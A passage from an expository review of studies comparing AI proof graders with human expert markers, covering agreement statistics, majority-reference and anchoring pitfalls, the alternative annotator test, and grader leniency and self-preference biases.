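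Across 14 models, ProofAutoGrader's average marks correlate with the experts' at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Each correlation is based on 14 pairs of averages, and each average covers 30 proofs. The correlations don't measure how often the grader marked an individual proof correctly.

In a hypothetical example, three models write ten proofs each. For each model, the AI grader passes one proof that the experts fail and fails one that the experts pass.

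| Model | Experts pass | Grader passes | Wrong verdicts | Grader's passes that experts fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 5 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 8 |

The averages are identical and the correlation is 1, but 20% of the verdicts are wrong. For the weakest model, half the proofs the grader passes are invalid. Constant bias also doesn't affect correlation, so it would still be 1 if the grader gave every model an extra point.

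A few models with extreme scores can also produce a high correlation. On the advanced problems, the experts gave 12 of the 14 models less than 25% of the available points, and gave the other two 38% and 66%. A grader that matched the experts on those two and gave each of the other 12 the same average score would have a correlation of 0.90, although it couldn't rank the 12. For 170 internal DeepMind systems, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87.

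Luong and colleagues also compared the marks on each of the 840 solutions. The most common confusion was between "incorrect" and "partial", which are worth 0 points and 1 point on the grader's scale, so it barely affects an average. Other errors were more serious, such as one on a problem about four positive numbers with 2(x + y + z + t) ≥ xyzt. A model combined this with a standard inequality, x + y + z + t ≥ 4(xyzt)^(1/4), to conclude that 8(xyzt)^(1/4) ≥ xyzt. This doesn't follow, because the premises show only that both quantities are at most 2(x + y + z + t), not which of them is larger. With x = 100 and the other numbers equal to 1, both premises hold, but 8(xyzt)^(1/4) is about 25 and xyzt is 100. ProofAutoGrader accepted the step, and the expert gave the proof 0.

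ProofAutoGrader made the opposite mistake on a geometry problem. A model took an unfamiliar route but left a condition out of its main lemma. The expert saw that the condition was easy to supply and gave 6 points, while ProofAutoGrader gave 0 because the lemma was false as written. Mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, and Luong and colleagues recommend using ProofAutoGrader alongside human verification when an individual mark has to be right.

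Their IMO-GradingBench measures agreement on single proofs, but under harder conditions, because the five AI graders see only the problem and the proof. It has 1,000 proofs, which experts' marks sort into four categories of roughly equal size (correct, almost, partial and incorrect). The best grader, o3, chose the experts' category for 54.0% of the proofs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 44.3%. Guessing would score about 25%. ProofAutoGrader also uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, but part of the contrast with its 0.93 comes from removing the reference solution and guidelines, not only from looking at proofs one at a time.

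### What a marking scheme adds

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, varied this context while keeping the proofs the same. Their dataset, ProofBench, has 435 proofs by three models for 145 competition problems. It is separate from DeepMind's similarly named problem set. Five experts with Putnam-level or national Olympiad experience marked the proofs from 0 to 7. The table gives the percentage of proofs for which an AI grader's mark was within one point of the expert mark.

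| Grader | Reference and marking scheme | Marking scheme only | Reference only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76.5 | 72.8 | 65.3 | 49.5 |
| GPT-5 | 73.2 | 74.9 | 57.0 | 46.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.7 | 70.0 | 39.9 | 36.6 |
| GPT-4o | 39.7 | 50.4 | 36.0 | 31.9 |

Newer models have replaced all four. The marking scheme, which lists what earns or loses points on a problem, helped much more than the reference solution. Five of the six models tested did best with the scheme alone, though often by less than the margin of error.

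Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, reports that 94 of the 435 expert marks were 6 or 7 and 122 were between 2 and 5. The remaining 219 were therefore 0 or 1, so a grader that gave every proof 0 would have come within a point of the expert mark on 50% of the proofs. Without either document, none of the six models did better than that. They also marked too generously, by 0.9 points on average for o3 and 2.6 for GPT-4o. With both documents, o3 showed almost no average bias towards high or low marks.

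These results can be reconciled with the Open Proof Corpus, where the reference solution made no clear difference. A pass-or-fail grader only has to notice that a proof fails, while a grader on the 0-to-7 scale also has to judge how far a failed proof got. Ma and colleagues found that o3 gave poor proofs (those with 0 to 2 points) about 1.7 points more without context than with it. Much of that increase would not change a fail to a pass.

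The final system, ProofGrader, gives o3 both documents and takes the median of five marks. Its marks were within one point of the experts' on 77.7% of the proofs and differed from theirs by 0.93 points on average. They were far too high about as often as they were far too low. More than one expert marked 41% of the proofs, and the experts were within one point of one another on 87.5% of those. Asking o3 to decide whether a proof was correct and list its main errors before marking it lowered its agreement within one point from 76.5% to 73.0%.

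The experts and the AI graders used the same marking schemes, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had written and the experts had judged reasonable in about 85% of cases. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different AI-written scheme, it agreed less with the experts. Some of ProofGrader's agreement with the experts therefore comes from using the same scheme. If a scheme awards 2 points for proving a particular lemma, graders don't have to decide for themselves whether that step needs a proof. Graders working outside competitions would rarely have such a scheme.

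### A harder test with planted errors

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) found lower agreement even with full marking schemes. The researchers took reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and planted subtle errors, each meant to lose a particular number of points. Two experts independently marked the resulting 48 proofs.

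The measure of agreement was quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for ordered marks that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so marks 4 points apart count 16 times as heavily as marks 1 point apart. The two experts had a weighted kappa of 0.76, gave the same mark to 58% of the proofs, and were within one point of each other on 85%. All 14 AI graders scored below 0.70 with the reference solution and marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them.

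The researchers then tried three published grading prompts on four models, including those used in ProofGrader and ProofAutoGrader. Each model marked every proof 16 times, and the researchers used the most common mark. The last column shows their own method, MABGrader, in which a model writes a defence of every possible mark from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly rates how fair the most promising ones are.

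| Model | MathArena prompt | ProofGrader prompt | ProofAutoGrader prompt | MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.35 |

The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of prompt. With the ProofGrader prompt, DeepSeek's marks were on average 0.7 points too low, and the other three models' marks were 1.3 to 2.2 points too high. Newer versions have replaced the DeepSeek, Google and Kimi models.

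With 48 proofs of six problems, the gap between 0.66 and the experts' 0.76 could be chance, but the gap between Kimi and the experts is too large for that. The proofs are also unusual because each is close to a correct official solution except where someone deliberately damaged it. They will mislead a grader that relies on resemblance to the reference more often than ordinary model-written proofs would. Ospanov and colleagues therefore measured performance on hard cases more than the agreement to expect on a typical batch.

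### Panels of graders

In August 2026, Grayzel asked whether cheap models could grade as well as expensive ones. The graders received a reference solution but no marking scheme, and a mark of 6 or 7 counted as a pass. On a sample of 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B agreed with the experts on 87.5% of verdicts (kappa 0.72). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 agreed on 85.5% (0.68) and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.0% (about 0.65). A grader that failed every proof would have agreed on 71.5%. Grading the sample cost $0.32 with gpt-oss-120B and $32.45 with Opus 4.7.

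The result supports the claim that the cheap model was at most 5 points worse, but not the claim that it was better. When Grayzel ran gpt-oss-120B on the same sample three more times, its agreement ranged from 82.9% to 86.3%. The makers of the two expensive models tested here have since announced newer flagship models.

Three cheap models then graded all 1,000 proofs, of which experts had passed 341. In the table, precision is the share of proofs passed by a grader that the experts also passed. The TNR column is calculated from the published figures. All columns except kappa are percentages.

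| Grader | Agreement | Kappa | Precision | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 80.1 | 0.60 | 64.0 | 95.3 | 72 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 84.2 | 0.67 | 71.6 | 88.9 | 82 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 0.72 | 81.5 | 81.2 | 90 |
| Majority of the three | 86.3 | 0.71 | 74.4 | 91.2 | 84 |
| Pass only if all three pass | 87.9 | 0.73 | 85.5 | 77.7 | 93 |

Requiring all three models to pass a proof, rather than a majority, cut wrong passes from 107 to 45 but raised wrong fails from 30 to 76. Overall agreement hardly changed, so the better rule depends on which mistake is worse. Someone collecting valid proofs as training data might prefer unanimity, while someone screening proofs for a human to read might prefer majority voting.

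The same trade-off appeared on ProofBench's 435 proofs, where a unanimous vote had a precision of 88.7% and a TPR of 58.5%, compared with 78.6% and 81.9% for a majority vote. Gemma went from the lowest kappa of the three models on IMO-GradingBench to the highest on ProofBench, and DeepSeek went from the highest to the lowest, so a panel chosen for its results on one benchmark may not be the best for another.

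A panel of AI graders helps less than one might expect because its members make many of the same mistakes. The three models jointly passed 45 of the 659 proofs that experts failed. If their errors had been independent, they would have jointly passed about 3. The marking scale explains some of this difference. Experts had given 32 of the 45 proofs a 4 or a 5, marks that the AI graders couldn't give. The closest they could give were 1 and 6. Grayzel had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, re-mark 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing any earlier marks. It agreed with the experts on 22 and with the panel on 18, and its verdict often depended on a narrow point, such as whether the proof could cite a classical theorem without proving it.

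MathArena, a platform that tests language models on recent mathematics, has humans make the final decision on marks. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how the MathArena team graded the 2026 USAMO, on which GPT-5.5 scored 98%. A jury of language models marked the proofs first. The team then reviewed every solution by hand, even when the jury agreed, because AI graders have known biases that can distort comparisons between models. Reviewing only the solutions on which the jury disagreed would have saved work, but it would have missed errors like the 45 proofs that all three of Grayzel's graders wrongly passed.

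## Human-human and human-AI agreement on the same material

The Open Proof Corpus measured human-human and human-AI agreement on different sets of proofs. The study of olympiad proofs with planted errors measured both on the same 48 proofs, and the experts agreed with each other more than with the AI graders.

Several other studies from 2026 report both human-human and human-AI agreement, and in some of them the AI agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another, or better. Part of that success comes from how the studies collected and compared the labels. Only the two mathematical studies asked people how good or how valid an argument was. The others asked what type of error it contained, what role a step played or how complete it was, so they provide only indirect evidence about agreement on validity.

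### Undergraduate answers and graduate proofs

*Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (Gohr, Lawn and colleagues, 2026) tested AI feedback on 65 answers to exercises from a first-year course at Imperial College London. Three students on the team wrote the answers, some with deliberate mistakes. Two markers divided the answers between them and a third marked all 65 independently, so each answer had two human marks from 0 to 5. The two marks were identical for 32% of the answers and within one point for 72%, and their correlation was 0.49. Gohr and colleagues compare these results with Moore's study of mathematics professors, who differed more over how serious a mistake was than over whether there was one.

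To produce the AI marks, one model wrote feedback on each answer, and a second model turned the feedback into a mark without seeing the answer. The team tried 40 combinations of model and workflow, had five different models do the conversion, and ranked each combination by the lowest of its five correlations with the human marks. On this measure, the top five scored between 0.49 and 0.57, which looks as good as the human markers or slightly better.

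But the human figure compares two individual marks, while the AI figures use a reconciled mark that one of the researchers settled after reviewing every disagreement. Suppose each human mark is the answer's true quality plus independent noise, and that two markers correlate at *r*. A third marker of the same ability would then correlate with the average of their marks at

r / √((1 + r) / 2)

which is 0.57 when *r* is 0.49. The third marker would correlate with the true quality at √r, or 0.70. If the reconciled marks lie somewhere between a plain average and the truth, a third human could expect a score between 0.57 and 0.70. The best AI combination only reaches the bottom of that range.

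Other choices raised the AI figures, as the team had used 32 of the 65 answers while developing its prompts and picked the top five combinations by their results on the same answers. Ranking by the worst conversion lowered the figures. The bottom five combinations scored between −0.01 and 0.16 on that measure, but between 0.47 and 0.55 with the most favourable converter. The sample is also small, so the human correlation of 0.49 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.28 to 0.66.

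Nader, Aljabea and colleagues (2026), in *GTBench*, collected verdicts on whether proofs were correct. Five language models each attempted 11 graduate-level graph theory problems under two prompts, one that asked directly and one that told them to reason step by step, which gave 55 proofs per prompt. Three people with extensive experience of grading graduate mathematics judged every proof. They saw the problem, the proof and a reference solution, but not the model's name or any AI verdict. The AI grader, GPT-4o, worked from the same three texts.

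| Pair | Kappa, asked directly | Kappa, step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Experts 1 and 2 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Experts 1 and 3 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Experts 2 and 3 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Expert 1 and GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Expert 2 and GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Expert 3 and GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.55 |

On average, the experts agreed with one another more than with GPT-4o, with a kappa of 0.68 versus 0.50 on the first set of proofs and 0.61 versus 0.57 on the second. With 55 proofs, each kappa is uncertain by about 0.25 in either direction, so the second gap could easily be due to chance. A current model might well do better than GPT-4o.

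Some of the experts' disagreement came from how they turned scores into verdicts. They scored each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and each expert then decided independently which of their own scores counted as correct, so two experts who both gave a proof 0.5 could reach opposite verdicts.

These kappas also depend heavily on which model wrote the proof. With the direct prompt, the experts accepted 81% of GPT-5's proofs and about 11% of those by the other four models. A rule that accepted every GPT-5 proof and rejected all the others would have had a kappa of about 0.65 with the experts, well above GPT-4o's 0.50 and close to the 0.68 between the experts. A high kappa on a mixture of proofs from one strong model and four weak ones is therefore only modest evidence that a grader can tell a valid proof from an invalid one by the same model.

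### Majority references

A reference that combines several experts' verdicts is usually more accurate than any one expert's, because their mistakes partly cancel out. This makes it a good standard for measuring a grader. But the grader has an advantage if it is compared with this reference while the experts are compared only with each other.

Suppose three experts are each right on 85% of proofs, an AI grader is right on 80%, and all four make their mistakes independently.

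| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One expert with another | 74.5% |
| The AI with one expert | 71.0% |
| The AI with the majority of the three experts | 76.4% |

The AI is less accurate than every expert, but it agrees with the expert majority more often than two experts agree with each other. The majority is right on about 94% of the proofs, so the AI's correct grades are rarely counted as disagreements. The AI agrees with individual experts less often than they agree with each other, as expected from its lower accuracy.

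Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaDiana*, studied AI agents solving mathematics and science questions. They had a language model label the function of each part of an agent's work, such as verification or tool use, and its labels matched the majority of human judgements 90.9% of the time. To know whether a person would do as well, one would need to compare that person's labels with the majority of the other people's.

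### When one label is much more common than the other

Zhou and colleagues also compared the AI with individual people on error types. Two human annotators and an AI labeller decided which of 17 error codes applied to each of 42 agent runs. The codes cover faults such as repeating the same steps or running out of budget, and one run can have several. The two humans agreed with each other on 86.8% of the decisions, and the AI agreed with each human on 88.0% on average.

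The gap of 1.2 points is about 9 decisions out of 714 (42 × 17), and decisions about the same run are not independent, so it is no evidence that the AI is the better labeller. Even a larger gap could be misleading if most codes don't apply to most runs. For example, a code might truly apply to 10% of runs, and two people might each notice it in 70% of those and wrongly apply it to 5% of the rest. They would agree with each other on 87% of runs, while a labeller that never used the code would agree with each of them on 88.5%.

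The labeller that never finds the error gets higher agreement because it raises no false alarms, whereas the two people do and rarely raise the same ones. The errors it misses are too few to lower its agreement much. Zhou and colleagues' labeller assigns some codes often, so it isn't doing this on every code. But its raw agreement, averaged over 17 codes, could be just as high if it missed most of the rare ones.

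A study of legal reasoning has the opposite imbalance, because nearly every answer was "yes". In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to assess freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The court's method has four steps, starting with whether the state interfered with the right and ending with whether the interference was proportionate. For each case, three senior law students trained in the court's case law received the facts, the court's own reasoning and two of the model's assessments. They independently recorded whether each step was present, then rated how comprehensive it was from 1 to 5. Neither judgment measures validity, since a step can be present and thorough but legally wrong.

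The students marked between 96% and 100% of the steps as present, depending on the prompt GPT-5.4 had received. Two raters who each mark 98% of steps as present will agree on 96% of them by chance. Agreement on whether a step is present is therefore almost no evidence of how well humans or AI judge legal reasoning.

The ratings for comprehensiveness vary more. Three AI judges, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, followed the same protocol as the students. Both groups ranked the three prompts in the same order. The students' averages were 3.95, 4.22 and 4.45, and the AI judges' were 3.61, 4.00 and 4.13. But Raina and colleagues found that the AI judges, though consistent with one another, aligned only weakly with the students, and concluded that AI judges were not a valid substitute for the students. As with ProofAutoGrader's marks, the averages were similar even though the AI and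 human judgements of the same text differed.

### When people have seen the AI's labels

People who see an AI's label before giving their own may move towards it, an effect known as anchoring. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, by Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), the human labels depended on the AI's from the start. The researchers recorded AI agents working on scientific tasks and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps by their role, for example as a hypothesis, a test or a piece of evidence. The labels don't measure whether a step is valid, but the study's main findings are based on them, including the finding that agents ignored evidence in 68% of their runs.

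Two domain experts reviewed the AI's labels. The paper reports 92.6% agreement between the experts and 95.7% between the experts and the AI, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the first is prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) and the second is raw agreement. If the experts gave each AI label a yes-or-no verdict, a PABAK of 92.6% corresponds to a raw agreement of 96.3%, slightly above the 95.7% between the experts and the AI.

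Ríos-García and colleagues had also improved the AI's prompts by having both experts criticise its labels on 50 training runs until the experts were satisfied. During this process, the experts' PABAK with each other rose from 85.8% to 92.6%. Clearer definitions, which the experts also used, may explain part of the rise. But two people reviewing the same labels will also agree more when fewer of the labels are doubtful. A human baseline should come from people who label runs without seeing the AI's labels, because otherwise it changes with the quality of the AI.

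Anchoring can raise both figures, but it often raises the AI's more. Suppose each of two experts adopts the AI's label without checking on a random share *s* of the items. Let *A* be the agreement between an expert and the AI on items the expert judges independently, and *H* the agreement between two experts who both judge independently. Then

expert–AI agreement = s + (1 − s)A

expert–expert agreement = s² + 2s(1 − s)A + (1 − s)²H

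If *A* and *H* are both 80% and *s* is 20%, the expert–AI figure rises to 84% and the expert–expert figure only to about 81%. The AI then appears to match an expert better than a second expert does, even though the two match equally well. If the experts adopt the AI's label on the same items, perhaps because they find the same ones difficult, both figures rise to 84%.

Comparing people who saw the AI's labels with people who didn't, on the same items, would measure how much the labels influence human judgments. AgentProcessBench came closest to this comparison with its second group of annotators, who matched the original labels less often without the models' suggestions.

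### Agreement that comes from the instructions

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026), a study of failure types, shows how much agreement depends on whether people and the AI have the same instructions. Twelve language models solved grade-school word problems in eleven languages. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 5, checked every transcript for one type of failure, in which a model notices a necessary detail of the problem and then drops or misuses it. Models can also fail in other ways, so this is again a judgement about the type of error.

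Native speakers of each language then reviewed 179 transcripts without seeing the AI's verdicts. They agreed with the AI almost perfectly on whether the final answer was correct (kappa 0.93), but barely more than chance on whether a wrong answer involved the dropped detail (0.09). The AI reported this failure in 66% of the wrong answers and the reviewers in 37%.

That result alone could mean the category was too vague for anyone to apply, so Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language judge the 142 transcripts with wrong answers, without seeing the first reviewer's labels. On the 121 transcripts that both reviewers could decide, their kappa with each other was 0.66, while each reviewer's kappa with the AI was below 0.1.

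The AI's prompt differed from the human instructions in four ways:

- Its definition also covered details that the model had invented.
- It asked the AI to look for evidence of every failure type in every transcript, while people answered one yes-or-no question about answers they had judged wrong.
- It gave no example, while people had one.
- It told the AI to judge against the reference answer.

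Beesetty then gave the same AI model the human reviewers' instructions word for word. On the 106 transcripts where the AI and both reviewers gave a definite answer, the AI's kappa with the second reviewer rose from 0.15 to 0.64, close to the kappa between the two reviewers. Its kappa with the first reviewer was 0.54. The AI's new verdicts had a kappa of only 0.20 with its verdicts under the old prompt.

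So a low agreement figure may reflect the prompt more than the model's ability to judge. But a high figure is also less impressive when graders share instructions. Both reviewers and the improved AI worked from the same example, and Beesetty notes that the reviewers may have agreed because the example led them both to the same narrow reading. The same doubt applies to ProofGrader, which used the same marking schemes as the experts.

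The human figure also leaves out the hardest cases, the 21 transcripts that the second reviewer marked "unclear". The kappa falls from 0.66 to 0.47 if these count as "yes" and barely changes if they count as "no". The study covers only eight kinds of word problem and used only one reviewer per language in each round.

The instruction to use the reference answer caused trouble where the benchmark was faulty. One problem describes a man's dogs as each having "13 puppies with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese translations leave out the spots. The reference answer for the share of spotted puppies is 89%, while the translated text supports 11%. In most of the 32 attempts at two versions of this problem in those languages, the models correctly solved the problem as translated. The AI grader still reported a dropped detail in 27 attempts, while the two sets of human reviewers reported one in 4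 and 8.

### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposed a procedure for deciding whether an AI can replace a human annotator. It requires at least three people to label the same items. For each person, it compares that person's labels and the AI's labels with those of the other people.

The procedure first sets one expert aside. For each item, the AI's score is the share of the remaining experts who gave the same label as the AI, and the excluded expert is scored the same way. Whichever has the higher score gets a point, and both get one if they tie. The advantage probability of each is the share of items on which it gets a point.

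The next step is to test statistically whether the AI's advantage probability is higher than the expert's minus an allowance, ε. The allowance is there because an AI is cheaper and faster than a person. The researchers suggest 0.2 when the people are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. The procedure repeats this test for every expert, with a correction for running several tests, and the AI passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

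For example, suppose three experts and an AI each judge 100 proofs valid or invalid, and the verdicts of experts 2 and 3 serve as the reference for comparing the AI with expert 1. The AI and expert 1 give different verdicts on 26 proofs. Experts 2 and 3 both side with expert 1 on 14 of these, both side with the AI on 6, and disagree with each other on the remaining 6, which count as ties. The AI and expert 1 each get a point for the 6 ties and the 74 proofs they agree on, so the AI scores 86 and expert 1 scores 94. The gap is 8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4.4. The AI succeeds against expert 1 with an allowance of 0.2 but not with an allowance of 0.1.

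The comparison of AI and expert is fairer than in most of the studies above, but the pass mark is generous. An AI can pass even if it is measurably worse than an expert. Anyone using the test to claim that an AI is as good as an expert should report the result for a much smaller allowance.

Most of the studies couldn't run the test because only two people rated each item.

| Study | What people judged | People per item | Human–human | Human–AI |
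|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gohr and colleagues | Quality of an answer | 2 | Correlation 0.49 | Correlation 0.49 to 0.57 with reconciled marks (best five) |
| Nader and colleagues | Validity of a proof | 3 | Kappa 0.48 to 0.83 | Kappa 0.48 to 0.64 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Type of error | 2 | 86.8% raw | 88.0% raw |
| Ríos-García and colleagues | Role of a step | 2 | PABAK 92.6% | 95.7% raw |
| Beesetty | Type of error | 2 | Kappa 0.66 | Kappa below 0.1, or 0.54 to 0.64 with the human instructions |

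Raina and colleagues also had three raters, but they rated legal completeness, so only the graph theory proofs can be used for validity. The full test needs the individual verdicts, but the published kappas are enough for a rough version, which compares how well each expert and GPT-4o agree with the other two experts.

| Expert set aside | Prompt | Expert's average kappa with the other two | GPT-4o's average kappa with the same two |
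|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asked directly | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| 2 | Asked directly | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 3 | Asked directly | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Step by step | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 2 | Step by step | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 3 | Step by step | 0.68 | 0.58 |

GPT-4o does better than an expert in only one comparison, with expert 2 on the step-by-step proofs. The other two experts agreed with each other most on that set (0.83), so expert 2 may have been applying a different standard there. A grader can look like a good replacement for an expert just because that expert disagrees with the others, so the test considers each expert in turn.

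The test doesn't remove the effects of anchoring or shared instructions, since both change the labels before the comparison starts. In its basic form it also gives little weight to rare errors. For example, suppose a third annotator, as accurate as the first two, also labels runs for the earlier error code, which applies to 10% of them. Each annotator is compared in turn with the labeller that never uses the code. The other two annotators both agree with that annotator rather than the labeller on 3.4% of runs, and with the labeller rather than that annotator on 4.7%. The labeller therefore beats all three annotators and, with enough runs, passes the test, although its TNR is zero.

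## Errors AI graders miss and valid steps they reject

An agreement rate doesn't show whether an AI grader passes invalid proofs, fails valid ones, or both. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, measured both kinds of error in university mathematics. Other researchers have read disputed proofs one by one to see what the grader and the expert disagreed about.

### Wrong passes and wrong fails

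Five language models attempted each of QEDBench's 272 upper-undergraduate and early-graduate problems. The 48 experts, all with at least doctoral-level coursework, marked each proof 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1. Two experts marked each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. A proof needs at least 0.9 to pass, and the experts passed 67.7%.

Seven AI judges then marked the same proofs using a rubric for each problem. The table shows three of the judges, all since replaced by newer models. Every column except kappa is a percentage. The agreement rates, the kappas and two of the harshness rates (for GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick) are calculated from the published figures.

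| Judge | Pass rate | Leniency rate | Harshness rate | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1 | 38.0 | 9 | 82 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2 | 39.6 | 12.3 | 79 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2 | 74.8 | 2 | 74 | 0.28 |

Out of every 1,000 proofs, DeepSeek-V3 passes 128 that the experts failed and fails 83 that they passed. These errors mostly cancel in its pass rate, which is the closest to the experts' of all seven judges. DeepSeek-V3 agrees with the experts on 79% of proofs, while a judge that passed everything would agree with them on 68%. GPT-5.2 Pro agrees with the experts more often than DeepSeek-V3 does, though its pass rate is slightly further from theirs.

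All three judges are far more likely to pass a bad proof than to fail a good one, and the weaker critics on Hard2Verify showed the same leniency with single steps. The judges' leniency persisted when Gonzalez and colleagues asked for a plain pass or fail, so the coarse marking scale doesn't explain it. They don't report how often two experts agreed before the third stepped in, so it is unclear how much of the 21% a second expert would also have disputed.

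Some submissions contained no proof because a model had timed out and returned only the problem and an error message. The experts gave these 0, while GPT-5.2 Pro gave some of them 0.25 or 0.5 for restating the problem. It also gave 0.25 to a proof about a different question because the proof was coherent. These marks raise a judge's average but not its leniency rate, since they still count as fails. Submissions with no proof are easy to fail, so the leniency rate on real but flawed proofs is probably a little higher than the published one.

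The judges' comments are a rough guide to their reasons. Each judge first gave only a number, then explained it in reply to a second prompt, so the explanation may not reflect what led to the mark. The paper's appendix lists the same GPT-5.2 Pro comment, word for word, next to a passing mark of 0.9 and a failing mark of 0.75.

### Why the bias changes with the subject

In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick graded 0.36 higher than the experts on average, and Qwen 2.5 Max graded 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, Grok 4 graded 0.15 lower than the experts on average, and DeepSeek-V3 graded 0.14 lower.

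Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that AI judges reward combinatorial arguments that merely look rigorous. They also suggest that, in complex analysis, experts accept standard steps left implicit, while judges penalize the omission. For example, a common way to compute an integral along the real line is to close the path with a large semicircle and show that the semicircle's contribution vanishes as its radius grows. A specialist may accept without proof that it vanishes for a familiar function, while a judge takes off marks for the missing estimate.

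Part of the reversal would appear even if a judge were equally lenient and equally harsh in every subject. If experts pass a share *v* of the proofs, then

judge's pass rate − experts' pass rate = (1 − v) × leniency rate − v × harshness rate

The judge can wrongly pass only bad proofs and wrongly fail only good ones, so the gap between its pass rate and the experts' depends on the share of bad proofs in a subject. At DeepSeek-V3's overall error rates, the gap is about zero when the experts pass 76% of proofs. The judge's pass rate is 19 points too high when they pass 40%, and 10 points too low when they pass 95%.

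In combinatorics, the experts passed 73% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs, 27% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 9% of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's. In complex analysis, they passed nearly everything the strongest models wrote.

This effect is probably too small to explain all of DeepSeek-V3's harshness in complex analysis. A proof that it wrongly fails usually loses only part of its mark, so a 10-point gap in pass rates should lower the average mark by less than 0.10, but the actual drop was 0.14. Extra strictness about implicit steps may account for the rest. Leniency and harshness rates for each subject would help separate the two explanations.

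The samples are also small. The combinatorics pass rates are consistent with a set of 11 problems, and the team's check for solutions available online, which covered 214 of the 272 problems, included only six in complex analysis. With about six problems, a judge that marked all five proofs of one problem 0.5 too low would lower its average for the subject by 0.08. The reversal is therefore evidence that a judge's overall bias may not hold in a particular subject, but weaker evidence of how large the bias is in complex analysis.

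### Formatting and same-family preference

A proof full of symbols and displayed equations can look rigorous even when it isn't. Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether this sways judges by correlating the density of mathematical typesetting in each proof with the marks. The correlation was 0.17 for Qwen 2.5 Max, 0.16 for Llama 4 Maverick and −0.04 for GPT-5.2 Pro, though the GPT-5.2 Pro figure is not statistically significant.

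These are simple correlations, so they could partly reflect denser proofs being better. But if so, GPT-5.2 Pro's marks should also rise with density, since they correlate fairly well with the experts' marks (0.69). Some bias towards dense notation is therefore plausible in the two most lenient judges, but it is small. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3% of the variation in Qwen's marks, so most of the leniency must have other causes.

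The team also tested whether judges favour proofs by models from their own family. After adjusting for the experts' mark and each judge's general strictness, the effect on a 0-to-1 scale was +0.033 for Gemini, −0.002 for Claude, −0.009 for GPT and −0.014 for DeepSeek. Only the Gemini judge marked proofs it had written; the others marked proofs by a related model, such as GPT-5.2 Pro judging GPT-5 Pro.

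Ma and colleagues seem to have found a much larger effect in ProofBench, where marks range from 0 to 7. The table shows how far each grader's average mark for each model's proofs was above or below the experts'.

| Grader | o3's proofs | Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs | DeepSeek-R1's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −0.37 | +0.31 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.09 | +1.42 | +0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.23 | +0.96 | +0.99 |

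Gemini overrates its own proofs by 1.42 points, but the other two graders also overrate Gemini's proofs more than o3's. Gemini's proofs seem easy to overrate, and Gemini is a generous grader in general. On average, the three graders mark their own proofs 0.68 points too high and the other models' proofs 0.30 points too high. Both averages weight every grader and every writer equally, so the difference of 0.38 is a fair estimate of self-preference. It is about 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale, close to the Gemini result in QEDBench.

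A grader can also mark its own proofs inaccurately without favouring them. ProofGrader, which is based on o3, differs from the expert mark by more than one point on 28.9% of o3's proofs, compared with 23.0% of all proofs. Yet o3 tends to mark its own proofs too low.

QEDBench does not rule out a different advantage for GPT-5.2 Pro, which wrote the first drafts of the rubrics. Experts then revised them, and Gonzalez and colleagues also cite the small same-family effects as reassurance. However, those effects show only whether a judge favours proofs from its own family, not whether it can more easily apply a rubric it drafted.

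### Whether the rubric matters

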